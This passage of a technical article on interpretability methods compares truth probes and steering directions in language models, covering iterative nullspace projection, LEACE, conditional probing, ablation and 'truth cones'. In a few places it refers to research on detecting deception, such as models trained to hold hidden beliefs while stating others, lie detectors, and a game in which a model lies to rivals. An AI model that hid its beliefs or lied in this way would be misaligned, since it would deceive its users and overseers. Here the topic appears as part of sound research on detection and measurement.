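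Another test changes the rival feature and keeps the statement fixed. Even if we don't know whether a difficult scientific claim is true, we know that its truth doesn't depend on what the user has just said about it. If a probe's score moves when the user's opinion changes, the probe isn't measuring truth alone. Schouten and colleagues ran similar checks by putting an unrelated sentence or a string of random characters before a statement. Neither should affect the statement's truth, but they often changed the probes' output. The test can't be used for every rival feature, because some, such as what most people believe, can't be changed by editing the prompt.

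Inputs that separate the two meanings are sometimes rare. If the meanings agree on 95% of the available inputs, we need about 500 inputs to expect 25 on which they differ, and if they agree on 99%, we need about 2,500. Jayabahu uses 25 as a minimum for a usable test. If the meanings agree on every available input, collecting more of the same kind won't help, and someone has to construct inputs on which they differ.

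One way to compare two probes is to test them on a model trained to believe one thing and state another. Cooney describes 13 such models, whose hidden beliefs showed up in their written reasoning and carried over to new tasks. Detectors based on activations did much worse on these models than on models that were only told to lie. Such models provide labelled conflicts between belief and statement that don't occur naturally. But the training may also change how they represent truth, so a probe that fails on one of them might still work on the original model.

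If none of this is possible, researchers can still say that the two probes have the same readout on the tested inputs, provided they name those inputs and leave open which meaning the probes have. There is little reason to delete either probe, because running a second linear probe takes almost no compute, and any input on which the two clearly disagree in later use is a possible separating input that researchers can examine and label.

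## Deciding whether orthogonal probes are copies

Researchers sometimes search for orthogonal probes by fitting a probe, removing its direction from every activation, and fitting another probe to what remains. If the second probe is also accurate, it can't be using the first probe's direction, but this is only weak evidence of a second truth feature because a single feature can support several accurate orthogonal probes.

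### Fit, remove, refit

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced the standard procedure, called iterative nullspace projection or INLP. They wanted to hide attributes such as gender from classifiers. If the first probe has the vector w, the removal step replaces each activation h with

h′ = h − (w·h / w·w) w

where w·h is the probe's score. Every edited activation scores zero along w, so the first probe can no longer tell any two inputs apart. The procedure then fits a new probe to the edited activations, removes its direction too, and continues until no new linear probe beats guessing.

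Ravfogel and colleagues tried this on word embeddings, which are vectors that represent single words. A linear classifier initially separated male-leaning from female-leaning words perfectly, but after 35 rounds its accuracy had fallen to 49.3%. They concluded that "dozens to hundreds" of orthogonal directions span the gender subspace.

Others have used the number of rounds to measure how many dimensions a concept has. Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, needed about 20 orthogonal probes to exhaust the information that distinguishes physically possible videos from impossible ones, and 40 to 80 for an object's direction of motion. *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) reports that accuracy fell from 70.1% to near chance within two or three rounds, and infers that physical plausibility has two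 or three main directions. For truth, *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* reports five mutually orthogonal directions in Llama-3.3-70B that are accurate on every kind of truth the paper covers.

The procedure guarantees the right angles in these results, so they aren't evidence about the models. Once the activations have no component along w, weight along w can't improve a new probe. Only the accuracy of the later probes is evidence, and its value as evidence depends on whether removing a probe's direction also removes the feature.

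### Removing a feature in one step

Orthogonal probes often don't represent separate features. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) used a single projection, along the difference between the class averages, to hide gender from linear classifiers about as well as INLP did in 35 rounds. The 35 rounds are therefore not evidence of 35 gender features.

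*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) explains why one step can be enough. A linear probe's average score on true statements equals its score on their average activation. If true and false statements have the same average activation, every linear probe gives them the same average score. For the convex losses normally used to fit probes, replacing varying scores with their average never increases the expected loss, so a constant guess does at least as well as any linear probe. Belrose and colleagues also prove the converse, that if no linear probe can beat a constant guess, the average activations must be equal.

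Many edits make the averages equal. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that changes the activations least. For a true-or-false label it simplifies to

h′ = h − [ w·(h − μ) / w·m ] m, with w = C⁻¹m

Here m is the average activation of true statements minus that of false ones, μ is the overall average, and C is the covariance matrix of the activations. The edit measures the feature along the best linear probe's vector w but subtracts it along m, the direction in which the feature moves the activations. INLP measures and subtracts along the same vector, so it leaves part of the feature behind whenever that vector and m point in different directions.

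INLP can remove many more dimensions than LEACE. Belrose and colleagues used both methods to try to remove information about 18 parts of speech from the language model BERT. LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 and still left enough information for a classifier to do better than always guessing the most common tag.

Erasing a true-or-false label in one step doesn't show that there is only one feature. There are only two averages, one for true statements and one for false, so editing along the direction between them is always enough to erase the label. If true statements in the data are also more widely believed, the same edit equalises the averages along both the truth feature and the belief feature.

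*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) also notes that after LEACE, nonlinear classifiers may still recover the label and a linear score can remain informative as measured by AUROC. For example, if three true statements score 1, 1 and −2 and three false ones all score 0, both groups average 0, but the AUROC is 0.67.

### One feature, two probes

In August 2026, Jin, Dong and colleagues, in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension*, gave a simple proof that the number of rounds isn't a property of the feature. Take a hidden number S and independent noise N, both normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The label depends only on whether S is positive. The activation has two coordinates:

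(S + aN, N)

If a = 0, the activation is (S, N). The best probe has weights (1, 0). Removing its direction leaves only N, which is unrelated to the label, so the count is one.

If a = 1, the activation is (S + N, N). The weights (1, −1) recover S exactly, since S + N − N = S. After we remove that direction, only the direction (1, 1) remains, and the score along it is S + N + N = S + 2N. This score has variance 1 + 4 = 5 and covariance 1 with S, so its correlation with S is 1/√5, or 0.447. For normally distributed variables with correlation ρ, the signs match with probability ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π, so the second probe predicts the label correctly about 65% of the time, which brings the count to two.

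Both versions contain the same information, because subtracting the second coordinate of (S + N, N) from the first gives (S, N). Jin and colleagues prove that the count is two for every nonzero a, whether or not the fitting method penalises large weights. LEACE removes S in one step in both cases. At a = 1, m points along (1, 0) and w along (1, −1), so LEACE subtracts S from the first coordinate and leaves (N, N).

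The word "dimension" causes part of the confusion. Jin and colleagues distinguish five meanings, only one of which changes when the coordinates are mixed.

| Quantity | Meaning | a = 0 | a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating dimension | Number of hidden variables that determine the label | 1 | 1 |
| Sufficient linear dimension | Fewest directions whose scores contain all the activation's information about the label | 1 | 1 |
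| Cross-covariance rank | Number of independent directions in which the activations covary with the label | 1 | 1 |
| Linear guarding rank | Fewest dimensions that a linear edit must remove to meet a stated standard of erasure | 1 | 1 |
| Iterative erasure count | Rounds of fitting and removing before a stated stopping rule applies | 1 | 2 |

### Making the count independent of coordinates

Mixing the coordinates changes the count because it changes which directions are at right angles. Jin and colleagues prove that the count stays the same if the rule for measuring angles changes along with the coordinates. Write an activation as a row x, and suppose the new coordinates are z = xA for an invertible matrix A. A probe with weights w then needs the weights A⁻¹w to give the same scores. If the old rule computes the inner product of two probe vectors as wᵀGv, the new rule must use AᵀGA in place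 of G, because

(A⁻¹w)ᵀ (AᵀGA) (A⁻¹v) = wᵀGv

The fitting method must also give equivalent probes in both coordinate systems, which means converting any penalty on the weights in the same way and breaking ties consistently. Every round then removes the same information in both systems, and the procedure stops at the same point.

The covariance matrix of the activations changes in exactly this way, so it is a natural choice for G. Two probes are then "orthogonal" when their scores are uncorrelated. In the example with a = 1, this version of the procedure removes S completely in the first round. Jin and colleagues also simulated eight-coordinate activations in which the target depended on two hidden variables. With ordinary angles, the count rose from two to eight in all 200 mixed versions, while the covariance-based count was always two. They stress that the covariance isn't the only matrix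 that works, and that the theorem doesn't make it the correct measure of meaning.

The proofs assume unlimited data. To see what happens in practice, Jin and colleagues ran the procedure with Joseph and colleagues' published settings on artificial activations with four coordinates. The probes had to predict an angle from its sine and cosine, which were either separate from two noise coordinates (a = 0) or mixed with them (a = 1). The table gives the number of runs, out of 20, in which a second probe was accurate enough for the procedure to continue.

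| Examples | Separate, a = 0 | Mixed, a = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 9 | 8 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 15 |
| 4,000 | 0 | 20 |

With 500 examples, a second probe often appeared by chance, but with 4,000 the two versions separated completely. At that larger size, the mixed runs accepted an average of 5.75 probes before failing or reaching the cap of eight. Each probe uses two directions, so the total would exceed eleven directions in a four-dimensional space, which is possible because the published procedure can return to directions it removed earlier. Weaker mixing, with a = 0.25, never produced a second acceptable probe, so the number of probes found in practice also depends on the stopping threshold.

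Activations from a real video model behaved similarly. Jin and colleagues fitted probes for whether a hand was touching an object, using the original coordinates and five invertibly mixed versions. Before they removed any directions, the AUROC was 0.822 in all six sets of coordinates. After they removed ten, a newly fitted probe averaged 0.665 in the original coordinates and 0.776 in the mixed ones.

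### Other sources of extra probes

When some coordinates are noisier than others, a probe orthogonal to the best one can still be very accurate. In the earlier example of truth stored in two coordinates, suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 in the first coordinate and 0.3 in the second. The best probe gives the first coordinate nine times as much weight, so its vector is (9, 1). The orthogonal vector (−1, 9) gives a score of 8t plus noise with a standard deviation of 2.7, where t is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. This second probe is right 99.8% of the time, even though the activations contain only one truth feature.

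Errors in estimating a direction have a similar effect. Jin and colleagues simulated 1,024 independent coordinates, the first of which determined the label. They estimated the mean difference from a sample, removed it, and fitted a new probe to fresh data. The new probe had an AUROC of 0.754 when the sample had 1,000 examples and 0.572 when it had 8,000. When they removed the true direction instead, the AUROC was 0.499. Many truth datasets have about a thousand statements, so estimation error alone could give a second probe an AUROC of 0.75.

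A second probe may also read a different feature that happens to correlate with the label. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (Guerner, Liu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with an imaginary language in which "go" occurs only in the singular and "walk" only in the plural. Suppose one coordinate holds grammatical number and the other holds the verb. Erasing the number coordinate removes no information about number, because number can still be inferred from the verb. Erasing all the information about number would mean erasing the verb as well.

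Guerner and colleagues therefore remove the correlation before measuring anything. They combine each number component with verb components drawn independently, so that number can't be predicted from the verb. This produces combinations that never occur in the language. Truth probes can be tested in a similar way, on statements chosen so that truth is unrelated to the suspected rival feature. A copy of the truth probe should still predict truth on these statements, unlike a probe for a feature that is merely correlated with it.

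### What the count can still describe

The count is still meaningful because it describes how a stated procedure behaves on a particular model's activations, in the coordinates that the model uses. Those coordinates aren't entirely arbitrary, since many models rescale each activation according to its length, and mixing the coordinates changes lengths. The count is also useful to someone who wants to hide a feature from linear probes by repeated removal and needs to know how many rounds that takes.

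Other evidence can also support a claim about the model's own coordinates. When Joseph and colleagues tried to change the direction of motion that a probe decoded, pushing along a single probe vector left an error of more than 80 degrees, while pushing along all of them together reduced it to less than half a degree. Jin and colleagues accept that such results remain valid in the original coordinates, but they object to treating the count itself as the number of dimensions the concept has. They recommend that anyone who reports a count also state the rule for angles, the probe's loss and penalty, the sample and the stopping rule.

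### Does the second score add anything?

A better way to test for redundancy is to keep the first probe's score and ask whether the second improves on it. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, developed this approach to find out what a layer of a language model adds to the model's input. For two probes with scores s₁ and s₂, the quantity to measure on held-out statements is

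gain = loss(label given s₁) − loss(label given s₁ and s₂)

Comparing the probes' separate accuracies would not show whether they are copies, because a weak probe may be right about exactly the statements that a strong one gets wrong. In the example from Jin and colleagues with a = 1, the second score predicts the label correctly 65% of the time on its own, but its gain is zero because the first score already equals S.

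Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, ran a test of this kind on the small language model Qwen2.5-1.5B. The first direction came from the differences between paired true and false statements, and the second was orthogonal to it. On 45 pairs of well-known facts, the first direction alone had an AUROC of 0.938, and the two together had 0.931. On 250 pairs of more obscure facts, adding the second raised the AUROC from 0.792 to 0.795. Adding the second direction therefore barely helped separate true from false statements in either set.

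A gain of zero is only weak evidence that the probes are copies when the first probe is well fitted. Any weighted sum of two linear probes is itself a linear probe, so if the first is already the best one for the data, a second can't add much, whatever feature it detects. A belief probe also adds nothing about truth once the truth is known, even though belief and truth are different features. A positive gain doesn't prove that there are two features, because two noisy copies can predict the label better together than either does alone.

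Repeating the test with a rival label, such as whether people believe each statement, is more informative. One model predicts this label from s₁ and the statement's actual truth value, and a second model also uses s₂. If the second probe tracks only truth, adding s₂ does not improve the predictions, but if it tracks popular belief, adding s₂ improves them considerably, provided that the data include misconceptions.

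### Do the probes fail together?

Separating inputs, such as misconceptions, provide another test. Two copies should rank them the same way, correctly if they are truth probes and in reverse if they are belief probes. The activations don't need to be edited first, because the second probe has no weight along the removed direction and so scores original and edited activations the same.

Shared failures are stronger evidence than shared successes that two probes have found the same feature. Two accurate probes are both right about most statements, but they are less likely to reverse the same group of statements unless they read something in common. Failing together on one family of inputs isn't enough, however. The two lie detectors that von Klinski and colleagues compared failed together on the formatting test but not when both answers followed a character's instructions.

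### Does averaging remove only noise?

If two probes are noisy copies, averaging their scores should preserve the feature and reduce the noise. Put both on a scale where true and false statements have average scores of 1 and −1, and suppose the scores vary around those averages with standard deviation σ. If the variation in the two probes has correlation ρ, the average of the two scores varies with standard deviation

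σ √((1 + ρ)/2)

Independent noise (ρ = 0) therefore shrinks by a factor of √2, while noise that the probes share completely doesn't shrink. The formula holds whatever the probes read, so an improvement on ordinary statements doesn't show that the probes are copies. The result on separating inputs is better evidence of whether they are. The next table assumes independent normal noise with σ = 1.

| Probes | Statements | AUROC of each | AUROC of the average |
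|---|---|---|---|
| Two truth probes | ordinary | 0.92 and 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Two truth probes | misconceptions | 0.92 and 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Truth and belief | ordinary | 0.92 and 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Truth and belief | misconceptions | 0.92 and 0.08 | 0.50 |

On misconceptions, truth and belief have opposite signs and cancel, so the average of the two scores is pure noise. The difference between the scores, s₁ − s₂, is even more useful. If the probes are copies, subtracting the scores cancels the feature and leaves only noise, so nothing about the statement should predict the difference. If topic, tone or popular belief predicts it on held-out statements, at least one probe responds to something the other doesn't.

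### Partial overlap

Many pairs will probably fall between these cases. Suppose probe A measures truth and probe B measures truth plus half of popular belief, with the same noise as in the table. On ordinary statements B looks better, with an AUROC of 0.98 against 0.92 for A. On misconceptions B falls to 0.76 while A stays at 0.92. B therefore doesn't behave like a copy of A, though it still usually ranks true statements above false ones, which a pure belief probe would not do on misconceptions.

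Overlap can also vary with the subject. On a mixture of obscure facts and questions about common misconceptions, Vicidomini found that the single truth direction had an AUROC of 0.638, while a probe that used the whole activation reached 0.841. On the obscure facts alone, the gap was much smaller, at 0.792 against 0.854. Vicidomini attributes this to the truth direction changing with the material, so that no single direction fits all of it well. The full probe may also have used cues other than truth. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* likewise concludes that different kinds of truth share some directions but not others.

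In such cases, whether two probes have found the same feature may have no yes-or-no answer. Suppose we call two probes the same if their scores have a correlation of at least 0.8. Probes A and B could have a correlation of 0.9, and so could B and C, while A and C have a correlation of only 0.62. A and B would then be the same, and so would B and C, but A and C would be different. Moving the threshold only changes which groups of probes cause this problem. It is more accurate to report how closely each pair agrees on each kind of input, and to choose a threshold only when a particular use of the probes requires one.

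## Comparing what two directions do to the model

Angles and predictions show how two probes relate to the activations, but not whether the model uses the information they detect. To test this, we change the activations along each direction, let the model continue, and compare what it does. Matching effects are not enough to show that the directions have the same causal role, because that also requires the same later computation.

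### Choosing the vector to push along

A probe vector is often a poor vector to steer with. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, explained why for brain recordings, where people tend to read a classifier's weights as a map of where a signal comes from. In one of their examples, the best classifier gives a channel with no information about the class twice the weight of the informative channel, because the uninformative channel helps to cancel noise. To see where the signal appears, they convert the weights w into

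a = Cw

where C is the covariance matrix of the activations. Each entry of Cw is the covariance between one coordinate and the probe's score, so a is the direction in which activations typically move when the score rises. It serves as an estimate of the representation vector.

Take the earlier example, in which truth adds (1, 0) to an activation and a confident tone adds (1, 1). Let t be 1 when a statement is true and 0 otherwise, and let c be 1 when its tone is confident and 0 otherwise. The activation is then (t + c, c), and its dot product with the probe vector w = (1, −1) is t. Suppose t and c are independent and each is 1 for half of the statements. Then the covariance matrix C has rows (0.5, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.25), and Cw is (0.25, 0), which points along truth's representation vector. Adding (1, 0) to an activation raises t by 1 and does not change c. Adding w amounts to raising t by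 2 and lowering c by 1, so either could cause a change in behaviour.

For the best linear probe, the conversion returns a multiple of the mean difference between true and false statements, because it undoes the probe's correction for within-class covariance. Fitted probes give nearly the same result. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) compared the vectors for 150 probes, which covered 25 tasks in two models. The converted vectors had a median cosine of 0.99 with the mean differences. Their median cosine with the original probe vectors was 0.30 in one model and 0.23 in the other. Conversion also made the vectors more stable. Among five refits of the same probe, the least similar pair had a median cosine of 0.99 after conversion and 0.82 to 0.84 before.

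But conversion can make two different features look alike. Suppose one coordinate records whether a statement is true and the other whether most people believe it, each as 1 or −1. The two agree on 90% of statements, which gives a covariance of 0.8. The truth probe (1, 0) and the belief probe (0, 1) are orthogonal, but conversion turns them into (1, 0.8) and (0.8, 1), which have a cosine of 0.98. Steering along the converted directions will therefore have nearly the same effect, whatever the model does with truth and belief.

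Haufe and colleagues also give a formula for converting several probes jointly, which would return (1, 0) and (0, 1) here. But it also separates probes that are copies of each other. If both coordinates hold truth plus a little independent noise, the formula again returns (1, 0) and (0, 1), although truth always moves the two coordinates together. It is safer to convert each probe separately, on texts where the suspected rival, such as belief, is unrelated to truth. There, the converted vectors of copies stay nearly parallel, while those for truth and belief point in different directions.

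The choice of vector matters for ablation too. Here are three ways to remove truth from the activation (t + c, c) in the first example.

| Edit | Activation afterwards | What happens to truth | What happens to tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the component along the probe vector (1, −1) | (t/2 + c, t/2 + c) | Still present in both coordinates | Unchanged |
| Remove the component along the representation vector (1, 0) | (0, c) | Gone | Gone from one coordinate |
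| Measure along the probe vector, subtract along the representation vector | (c, c) | Gone | Unchanged |

The last edit is the same as LEACE's, apart from a constant. Each edit should replace the removed component with its average over many texts, not with zero. If activations always have a large component along a direction, setting it to zero makes every activation unusual, whether the statement is true or false.

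### Matching the size of the push

We can compare the effects of two directions only if we push equally hard along both. The simplest way is to give both vectors length 1 and add the same multiple of each. Sadeghi and Becker express that multiple as a share of the activation's length, so a push of strength a along the unit vector v turns the activation h into h + a‖h‖v. Without scaling like this, a strength chosen for one model means little in another. For example, the average within-class variance per coordinate was about 0.01 in one of their models and 4,000 to 7,000 in another.

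Equal lengths don't guarantee equal disturbance, because later layers can be much more sensitive to one direction than to another. Sadeghi and Becker therefore also match the side effect on unrelated text:

K = average over neutral texts of KL( p₀ ‖ p_T )

Here p₀ and p_T are the model's next-token probabilities without and with the push, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them. They measured K on 200 sentences from Wikipedia, chose a small value of K, and compared the directions' effects at the strengths that produced that value. For small pushes, K grows with the square of the strength, so they interpolated between the tested strengths using √K, which is roughly proportional to strength. They note that two directions with equal K on neutral text may still disrupt the task itself by different amounts.

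Random directions used for comparison should also be matched by side effect. In a further experiment, Sadeghi and Becker steered three models towards "I don't know" on questions about facts. Among wrong answers to questions that the model sometimes got right when asked repeatedly, this steering corrected 11%, 3% and 3%. Random directions with the same side effect corrected 6%, 6% and 9%, so the corrections don't show that steering towards "I don't know" helped the models retrieve facts. As with cosines, a direction fitted to shuffled labels is a stricter control than a random one.

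Both directions should also be estimated from the same kind of text. Sadeghi and Becker found that a sentiment direction between the best probe and the mean difference steered 27–56% more strongly than the mean difference. When they matched the texts used to estimate the directions to those used for steering, the advantage disappeared in two models and shrank in the third.

### Comparing effects prompt by prompt

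An average effect depends heavily on which prompts are included. Sadeghi and Becker asked each question once normally and five more times with random sampling. They called a wrong answer confident if at least four of the five samples repeated it, and uncertain if at most two did, provided that no sample was correct. The table shows how much steering raised the share of "I don't know" answers, in percentage points.

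| Model | Uncertain errors, mean difference | Confident errors, mean difference | Uncertain errors, random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 44 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 30 | 4 | 9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 18 | 2 | 1 |

The same vector's effect looks large on a test where most of the model's answers are uncertain and close to zero on a test where most are confident. Adding larger random vectors also changed uncertain answers far more than confident ones. Two unrelated directions can therefore affect similar prompts just because the model's answers to those prompts are easy to change.

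Two directions can also have the same average effect without affecting any of the same statements. In a set of 100 statements, for example, one direction might reverse the model's answers on 40 about geography and the other on 40 about animals, giving both an effect of 40%.

We can add each direction to the model's activations, record how much it changes the log-odds of "true" against "false" on each prompt, and correlate the two sets of changes. Correlating refits of the same direction shows how high the correlation could be. Some prompts change more than others whichever direction we add, which also raises the correlation, and pairs of random directions show by how much. Comparing only prompts with similar starting log-odds removes most of this effect.

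Varying the question is as useful as varying the statement. Pushing the model along a truth direction should change its answer to "Is this true?" more than its answer to "Do most people believe this?", and pushing it along a belief direction should change the second answer more. Asking "Is this false?" distinguishes a truth direction from one that only makes the model agree, because a push towards truth should produce "no" while a push towards agreement should still produce "yes".

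### Measuring one direction after ablating the other

Two directions may have similar effects because one acts through the other. To check this, we can ablate one direction, v, and measure the score along the other, w, in later layers. The change in score at the ablated layer is uninformative because, if v has length 1, removing it from an activation h changes the score along w by exactly −(v·h)(w·v), which is zero whenever v and w are orthogonal. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* that orthogonal directions can still influence each other in later layers. They call two directions representationally independent only if ablating either one leaves the activations' cosine with the other unchanged at every layer examined.

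A probe vector applies only to its own layer, so it makes sense to fit a separate probe for the second feature at each later layer, using unedited activations, and then freeze it. We also need to ablate random directions that account for as much of the activations' variation as the direction being tested, because general damage from ablation could lower every probe's score.

Ablating one direction may lower the other's probe score but not vice versa. In the game where a model should tell allies the truth and lie to rivals, the prescribed answer depends on the true bit. Ablating a direction that the model uses for the bit should disrupt a later probe for the prescribed answer, while ablating the prescribed answer's direction should leave the bit readable. Such an asymmetry would be good evidence that the model computes one feature from the other. If each ablation lowers the other score, the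 two directions may carry the same quantity, or they may carry two quantities that a later layer combines. If neither ablation affects the other score, the directions may be unrelated, or they may be separate copies of the same quantity.

### Ablating both directions

Ablating both directions at once makes side-by-side copies easier to detect. Suppose the model's decision depends on two stored values, both 1 for a true statement, and ablation sets a value to 0. How much the decision drops then depends on how later layers combine the values.

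| What later layers use | Drop after ablating the first | Drop after ablating the second | Drop after ablating both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average of the two | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| The larger of the two | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The smaller of the two | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the model uses the larger of the two values, either direction can substitute for the other, so only ablating both reveals that the model uses them. Something similar happens in real models. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) note in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that normally inactive backup components can take over after an ablation and hide its effect. If the model uses the average, the effects of the two ablations add up. The same would be true of two unrelated features that both contribute to a decision, so additivity alone doesn't distinguish copies from separate features.

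Log-odds are a better scale for comparing ablations than probabilities or counts of reversed answers, which can make two directions look like substitutes when their effects simply add. Suppose the log-odds of answering "true" start at 4 and each ablation lowers them by 3, taking them to 1 after one ablation and to −2 after both. The probability of "true" then falls from 98% to 73% after either ablation alone and to 12% after both, a drop of 25 points for one and 86 for the pair. If we count only reversed answers, neither ablation alone has any effect and the pair reverses the answer, as if one direction had been a perfect backup for the other.

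If the two directions aren't orthogonal, removing the second can restore part of the first, so a joint ablation has to remove the whole plane they span. A fair control removes one of the two directions together with a random one.

### Truth cones

Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, searched for truth directions by their effects instead of their accuracy. They gave models simple statements about cities, chemical symbols and classes of animals, with instructions to answer "Yes" to true statements and "No" to false ones. They then used gradient descent to search for vectors that met three conditions. Adding the vector should make the model answer "Yes" to false statements, while ablating it should make the model answer "No" to true ones and barely change its responses to unrelated instructions.

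They searched for sets of one to five orthogonal vectors. Mixtures of the vectors in a set, using no negative weights, form a cone, and they wanted every direction in the cone to have the desired effects. To test this, they drew 64 random mixtures from each cone. The answer-switching rate is the percentage of truthfully answered prompts whose answers became untruthful after ablation.

| Model | 1 dimension (mean difference) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
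|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 98.6 | 45.1 | 67.2 | 78.9 | 65.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 97.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 100 | 100 | 53.7 | 43.1 | 27.1 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B each contain a cone of at least five dimensions that mediates truth. They suggest that its axes may correspond to properties such as certainty, modality or subject matter, but they haven't found a meaning for any axis. The number of dimensions is also unclear in the smaller models. In Qwen2.5-3B, the rate is lower for two dimensions than for three, four or five.

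Ablating a single direction reverses nearly 100% of the model's answers, so the directions aren't backups for one another. If the model stored truth along several orthogonal directions and any one of them were enough, ablating one would leave its answers unchanged. The model might need all of them, but a less interesting explanation also fits.

Suppose every activation has a component of 10 along some direction e, whatever the statement. The component along a perpendicular direction d determines the answer, with +1 giving "Yes" and −1 giving "No". Let v = 0.95e + 0.3d, which has a length of about 1. Ablating v from a true statement's activation shifts the component along d from +1 to about −1.9, so the model outputs "No". Adding 5v to a false statement's activation shifts it from −1 to +0.5, so the model outputs "Yes". The vector v therefore meets the first two conditions, although it points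 mostly along e, where the activations never vary. It can also meet the third if later layers make little use of e on unrelated text. Replacing the component along v with its average, instead of removing it, would reveal the problem, because the true statement would stay at about +0.9 along d and the model would still output "Yes".

The directions that Yu and colleagues found may control agreement instead of truth. The published results don't rule this out, because the affirmative answer always meant that the statement was true. They also don't include switching rates for random directions. The directions don't seem tied to one word, since "true" and "false" worked about as well as "Yes" and "No", and the models sometimes answered "Sí" or "Nein" when their vocabulary was unrestricted. Asking whether each statement is false would help to distinguish agreement from truth.

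Yu and colleagues also found that, in Gemma-2-9B, the first vector of each cone had a cosine of 0.12 to 0.23 with the mean-difference direction, while the other vectors had cosines below 10⁻⁸ in magnitude. They take this as confirmation that the remaining axes encode additional structure. But random directions in an activation space of this size typically have cosines of around 0.02, so values this close to zero almost certainly come from the optimisation procedure and not from the model.

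### How 800 vectors can share one direction

Many orthogonal vectors can have the same effect on a model. In 2024, a participant in MATS, an AI safety research training programme, started with a vector that made the small model Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat answer in Python code when added at layer 8. The participant then used gradient descent to search for another vector that was orthogonal to the first but produced similar activations at layer 16, then for one orthogonal to both, and so on. More than 800 of these vectors still mostly made the model write code.

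It seems unlikely that the model has 800 separate features for writing code, and people suggested several other explanations at the time. The model may store common features redundantly so that it can combine them with many others. Each vector may stand for one of the many tokens typical of code. The vectors may work by producing activations that never occur naturally, since they needed a length of about 20, compared with 7 for the original. Or the layers in between may turn orthogonal pushes into nearly parallel ones. The vectors did produce similar activations at layer 16, unlike random vectors, but the search had optimised for that similarity.

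The simplest proposal was that every vector has a small component along one direction that triggers code. It may seem impossible for 800 mutually orthogonal vectors to lean towards the same direction, but Bessel's inequality shows how much room there is. If v₁, …, v_k are orthogonal vectors of length 1, and d is any vector of length 1, then

(v₁·d)² + (v₂·d)² + … + (v_k·d)² ≤ 1

If all k cosines equal c, this becomes kc² ≤ 1, so c can be at most 1/√k. For 800 vectors the limit is 1/√800, or about 0.035. The vectors can all reach it at once, by taking

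d = (v₁ + v₂ + … + v₈₀₀) / √800

This d has length 1, because the squared length of the sum is 800. Its inner product with each vᵢ is 1/√800, because all the other terms are zero.

A vector of length 20 with a cosine of 0.035 moves an activation 0.7 along d. The original vector, of length 7, would need a cosine of only 0.10 to do the same. In the model's 2,048 dimensions, random cosines have a standard deviation of 0.022, so none of the 800 vectors would stand out as close to d.

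The evidence on whether such a direction caused the model to write code is mixed. Averaging the first 20 vectors and scaling the average up to their original length still produced code, which fits the proposal. But the unscaled average produced none. Every vector has the same component along d, so the average has it too. If only that component mattered, the unscaled average should also have produced code. Nonlinear processing in later layers must therefore play some part.

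The same inequality applies to the truth cones. Five orthogonal vectors can each have a cosine of up to 1/√5, or 0.45, with a single direction, which is enough for steering. In Gemma-2-9B, the vectors' cosines with the mean difference are tiny, so the mean difference is not that shared direction, but another direction, such as one for saying yes, could be. The cones therefore show that several directions can change the model's answer, but not whether the model has several truth features. Steering more weakly and recording the log-odds for each statement could show whether the five vectors affect different statements, which can't be seen when the switching rate is 100%.

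### When an intervention opens a new pathway

Two directions can also have identical effects even when the model normally uses only one of them. Makelov and colleagues demonstrated this with activation patching, which replaces an activation's component along a direction with its value on another input. Their smallest example is a network that copies a number x. Its three hidden values are (x, 0, x), and its output is 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The next table shows what happens when the input is 1 and the patch comes from an input of 5.

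| Patched direction | Hidden values | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| (0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Both patches make the network behave as if the input had been 5, but only the third hidden value normally carries the input to the output. The first varies with the input but is disconnected from the output, while the second is connected to the output but is always 0. Patching along the sum of these two directions uses the variation in the first value to make the second nonzero, which changes the output. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion.

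Ablation is misleading in the same way. Removing either direction changes the output from x to 0, but removing both changes it to −x. Together, the ablations subtract twice the original signal, which is a warning sign that at least one of them created an effect instead of removing one.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in the language model GPT-2 Small. If a sentence mentions Mary and John and then has John hand something to someone, the model can supply "Mary" as the recipient by tracking which name came earlier. They used gradient descent to find directions that carry this information in the layer 8 MLP (a block of neurons), which earlier work had found to contribute little to the task, and in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. The figures give how far each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. A figure above 100% means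 that the model came to prefer the wrong name on average.

| What they patched | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by gradient descent | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

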